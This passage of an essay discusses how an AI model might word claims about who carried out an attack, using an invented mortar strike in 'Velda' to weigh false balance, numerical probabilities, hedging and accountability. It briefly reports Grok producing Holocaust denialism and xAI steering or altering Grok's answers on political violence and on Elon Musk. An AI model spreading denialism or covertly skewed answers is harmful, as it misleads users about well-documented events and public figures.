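Relaying every party's claim leads to false balance. Suppose the assistant does this for Velda. The army denies firing, its defence ministry repeats the denial, and a friendly foreign government says it believes the ministry. The rebels make one accusation. The reader sees three statements against one, although all three may rest on the same unchecked log. Limiting each side to one sentence doesn't solve this, because equal space still suggests equal evidence. The side with the weaker case benefits as long as it keeps making statements.

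Leaving out the denial would also be unfair. On these figures, there is about a 25% chance that the army is innocent, and a reader who finds its denial later may think the assistant hid it. The assistant can instead give the denial once, with any supporting evidence: "The army denies this and has published a firing log, which no outsider has checked." If no evidence supports the denial, a few words are enough.

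But an assistant that does this is weighing claims, which the rule was meant to prevent, and I don't see how to solve that problem.

### A numerical estimate

The shortest answer drops the probability words:

> There is about a 75% chance that the army fired the shells, and about a 25% chance that the rebels did.

A single number is harder than "likely" for readers to interpret as they prefer, and it probably loses less meaning in translation. If investigators eventually establish who fired, testers can score the number without first guessing what the assistant meant.

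It is much less clear that the number means anything. The 75% for Velda depends on somebody's guess that three shells in two minutes are 3 times as probable if the army was firing, and a language model may not even make such a guess. Its percentages partly reflect which numbers are common in its training text. Producing numbers also made people more overconfident, though nobody seems to have tested whether it has the same effect on models.

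A word chosen from a bad estimate is as wrong as the number would be, and defenders of numbers can argue that the error is harder to catch. But a number is easier to quote. "AI gives 75% chance that army shelled market" would make a headline, and few readers would ask how often the assistant's 75% claims turn out to be true. Checking even one level of confidence would take roughly 70 resolved cases, so a developer that publishes such figures now should say that nobody has checked them on attacks. Rounding to the nearest five or ten percentage points and giving a range would at least avoid claiming more precision than the evidence allows.

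### Flat statements for settled cases

The last rule divides cases into settled and live ones. Velda is live, so the assistant hedges:

> Mortar shells killed at least 31 people in the market. The army probably fired them, but this is still in dispute.

If asked about Katyn, an assistant following this rule would write, "The Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners in 1940", without a hedge or a percentage. This rule is the closest of the four to what Anthropic asks of Claude. It keeps an assistant from casting doubt on well-documented murders. The American fact-checker PolitiFact reported that Grok did this in May 2025, when it produced Holocaust denialism. The rule also makes hedges more informative. If an assistant hedges about everything, readers can't tell that its doubt about Velda is different from its doubt about Auschwitz.

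Someone has to decide which cases are settled, and mistakes are harmful. A model trained only on Soviet newspapers from the 1950s would have wrongly called German guilt for Katyn settled. A government can also make a settled case look disputed by denying the findings every year.

The test therefore has to depend on the evidence, not on whether anyone objects. A developer could require at least two independent kinds of evidence, no rival explanation supported by evidence, and a probability above 99%, where the American scale ends. The claim that the United States was responsible for the Minab strike would pass, but any claim about who fired the rocket at al-Ahli would fail. If a perfectly calibrated assistant made a thousand accusations without a hedge, each at 99% probability, about ten would be false.

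The rule also doesn't specify how strongly to hedge when responsibility is still unsettled. An assistant could say "probably", "possibly" or "both sides blame each other" and still comply, so the rule has to be combined with one of the others.

### Who stands behind "we assess"?

An intelligence estimate is reviewed before it is released, and the agency may have to explain itself to Congress if the estimate turns out to be wrong. An assistant writes its answer in seconds, normally nobody checks it before the user reads it, and the next user may get different wording. If 100,000 people ask about Velda and the assistant drops the hedge in 3% of its answers, 3,000 people will read an unhedged accusation against the army. A newspaper could correct its article, but those 3,000 people will probably never hear of the mistake.

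The company behind the assistant can also change its answers quickly. On 6 July 2025, xAI told Grok to be "politically incorrect". When the New York Times tested it again, Grok said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016, according to the technology site The Decoder. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the Times' questions. A claim about which side commits more political violence is a claim about responsibility, so a company could presumably change what its assistant says about an army in the same way. It could also protect an individual. In February 2025, users found that someone had altered Grok's responses to stop it naming Elon Musk as a spreader of misinformation, PolitiFact reported.

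Reviewers don't guarantee accuracy. The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons had many reviewers and was still wrong. A user can also immediately ask an assistant what its accusation is based on, which hardly anyone can ask an intelligence agency. Developers could add some of the process that assistants lack. They could publish every version of their instructions with its date, as xAI partly does, and test the assistant on the same set of invented attacks after each update to see whether its accusations change. They could also name a person to handle complaints from people the assistant has accused.

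These measures would catch recurring mistakes, but each answer would still lack an author who had thought about it and would defend it. An assistant should therefore avoid "we assess", which implies that a group of people weighed the evidence together. It could instead write "Based on these reports, the army probably fired the shells", which implies only that it drew a conclusion from the reports. Citing a named body solves part of the problem, because the UN monitors, for example, answer for their own finding, but nobody has checked whether the assistant repeated that finding correctly.

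### A combined answer

An assistant can take something from each rule. On 10 May it might write:

> Mortar shells killed at least 31 people in the market in Velda on 3 May. The army probably fired them. I put that at about 75%, and anything from 65 to 85% is reasonable. Three shells landed within two minutes, which is hard to explain as a misfire, and two residents heard firing from hills that the army holds. The army denies it and blames a rebel misfire. It has published a firing log, but no outsider has checked it. UN monitors say the shells came from the north, where both sides have mortars. My estimate is based on reports up to 10 May, and radar records or an independent check of the log could change it.

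The assistant states the deaths first and without a hedge because nobody disputes them. The range applies only to this case and does not define "probably". The words "I would put that" show that the estimate is the assistant's own. The assistant reports the monitors' finding separately and claims no more than they did. It makes no claim about intent because none of the evidence shows whether the gunners were aiming at the market. If a user asks about intent, the assistant should explain that the evidence doesn't show it.

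Experiments support some parts of this answer better than others:

| Part of the answer | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| The act, stated flatly | Indirect. Nearly all of Wark's analysts read a plain "are" as close to 100% |
| A probability word with a number | Good for forecasts and intelligence reports; untested for accusations |
| A range for this case | Mixed. Ranges help people understand the intended probability, but people reason less accurately with them than with single figures |
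| The basis | Some. People judged an AI's puzzle moves better when it described the piece precisely |
| The main dissent | None found |
| The date | None found |
| What would change the estimate | Indirect. People can understand this idea when someone explains it |

An assistant should give its best estimate alongside the range, because readers could otherwise choose whichever part of the range suits their side. It should explain the basis for the estimate briefly, because a long explanation makes an answer more convincing even when it is wrong.

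The dissent most needs testing. It could give readers a second explanation to consider, or it could lead them to think the evidence is evenly balanced. It could also harm the rebels, if people think worse of anyone an answer mentions as a suspect. Researchers could find out by showing people the Velda answer with and without the army's denial and asking how probable they think it is that each side fired.

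If a user asks for a single line, the assistant can leave out the evidence and the dissent but should keep the estimate and the date, as in "Probably the army, about 75% on the evidence up to 10 May."
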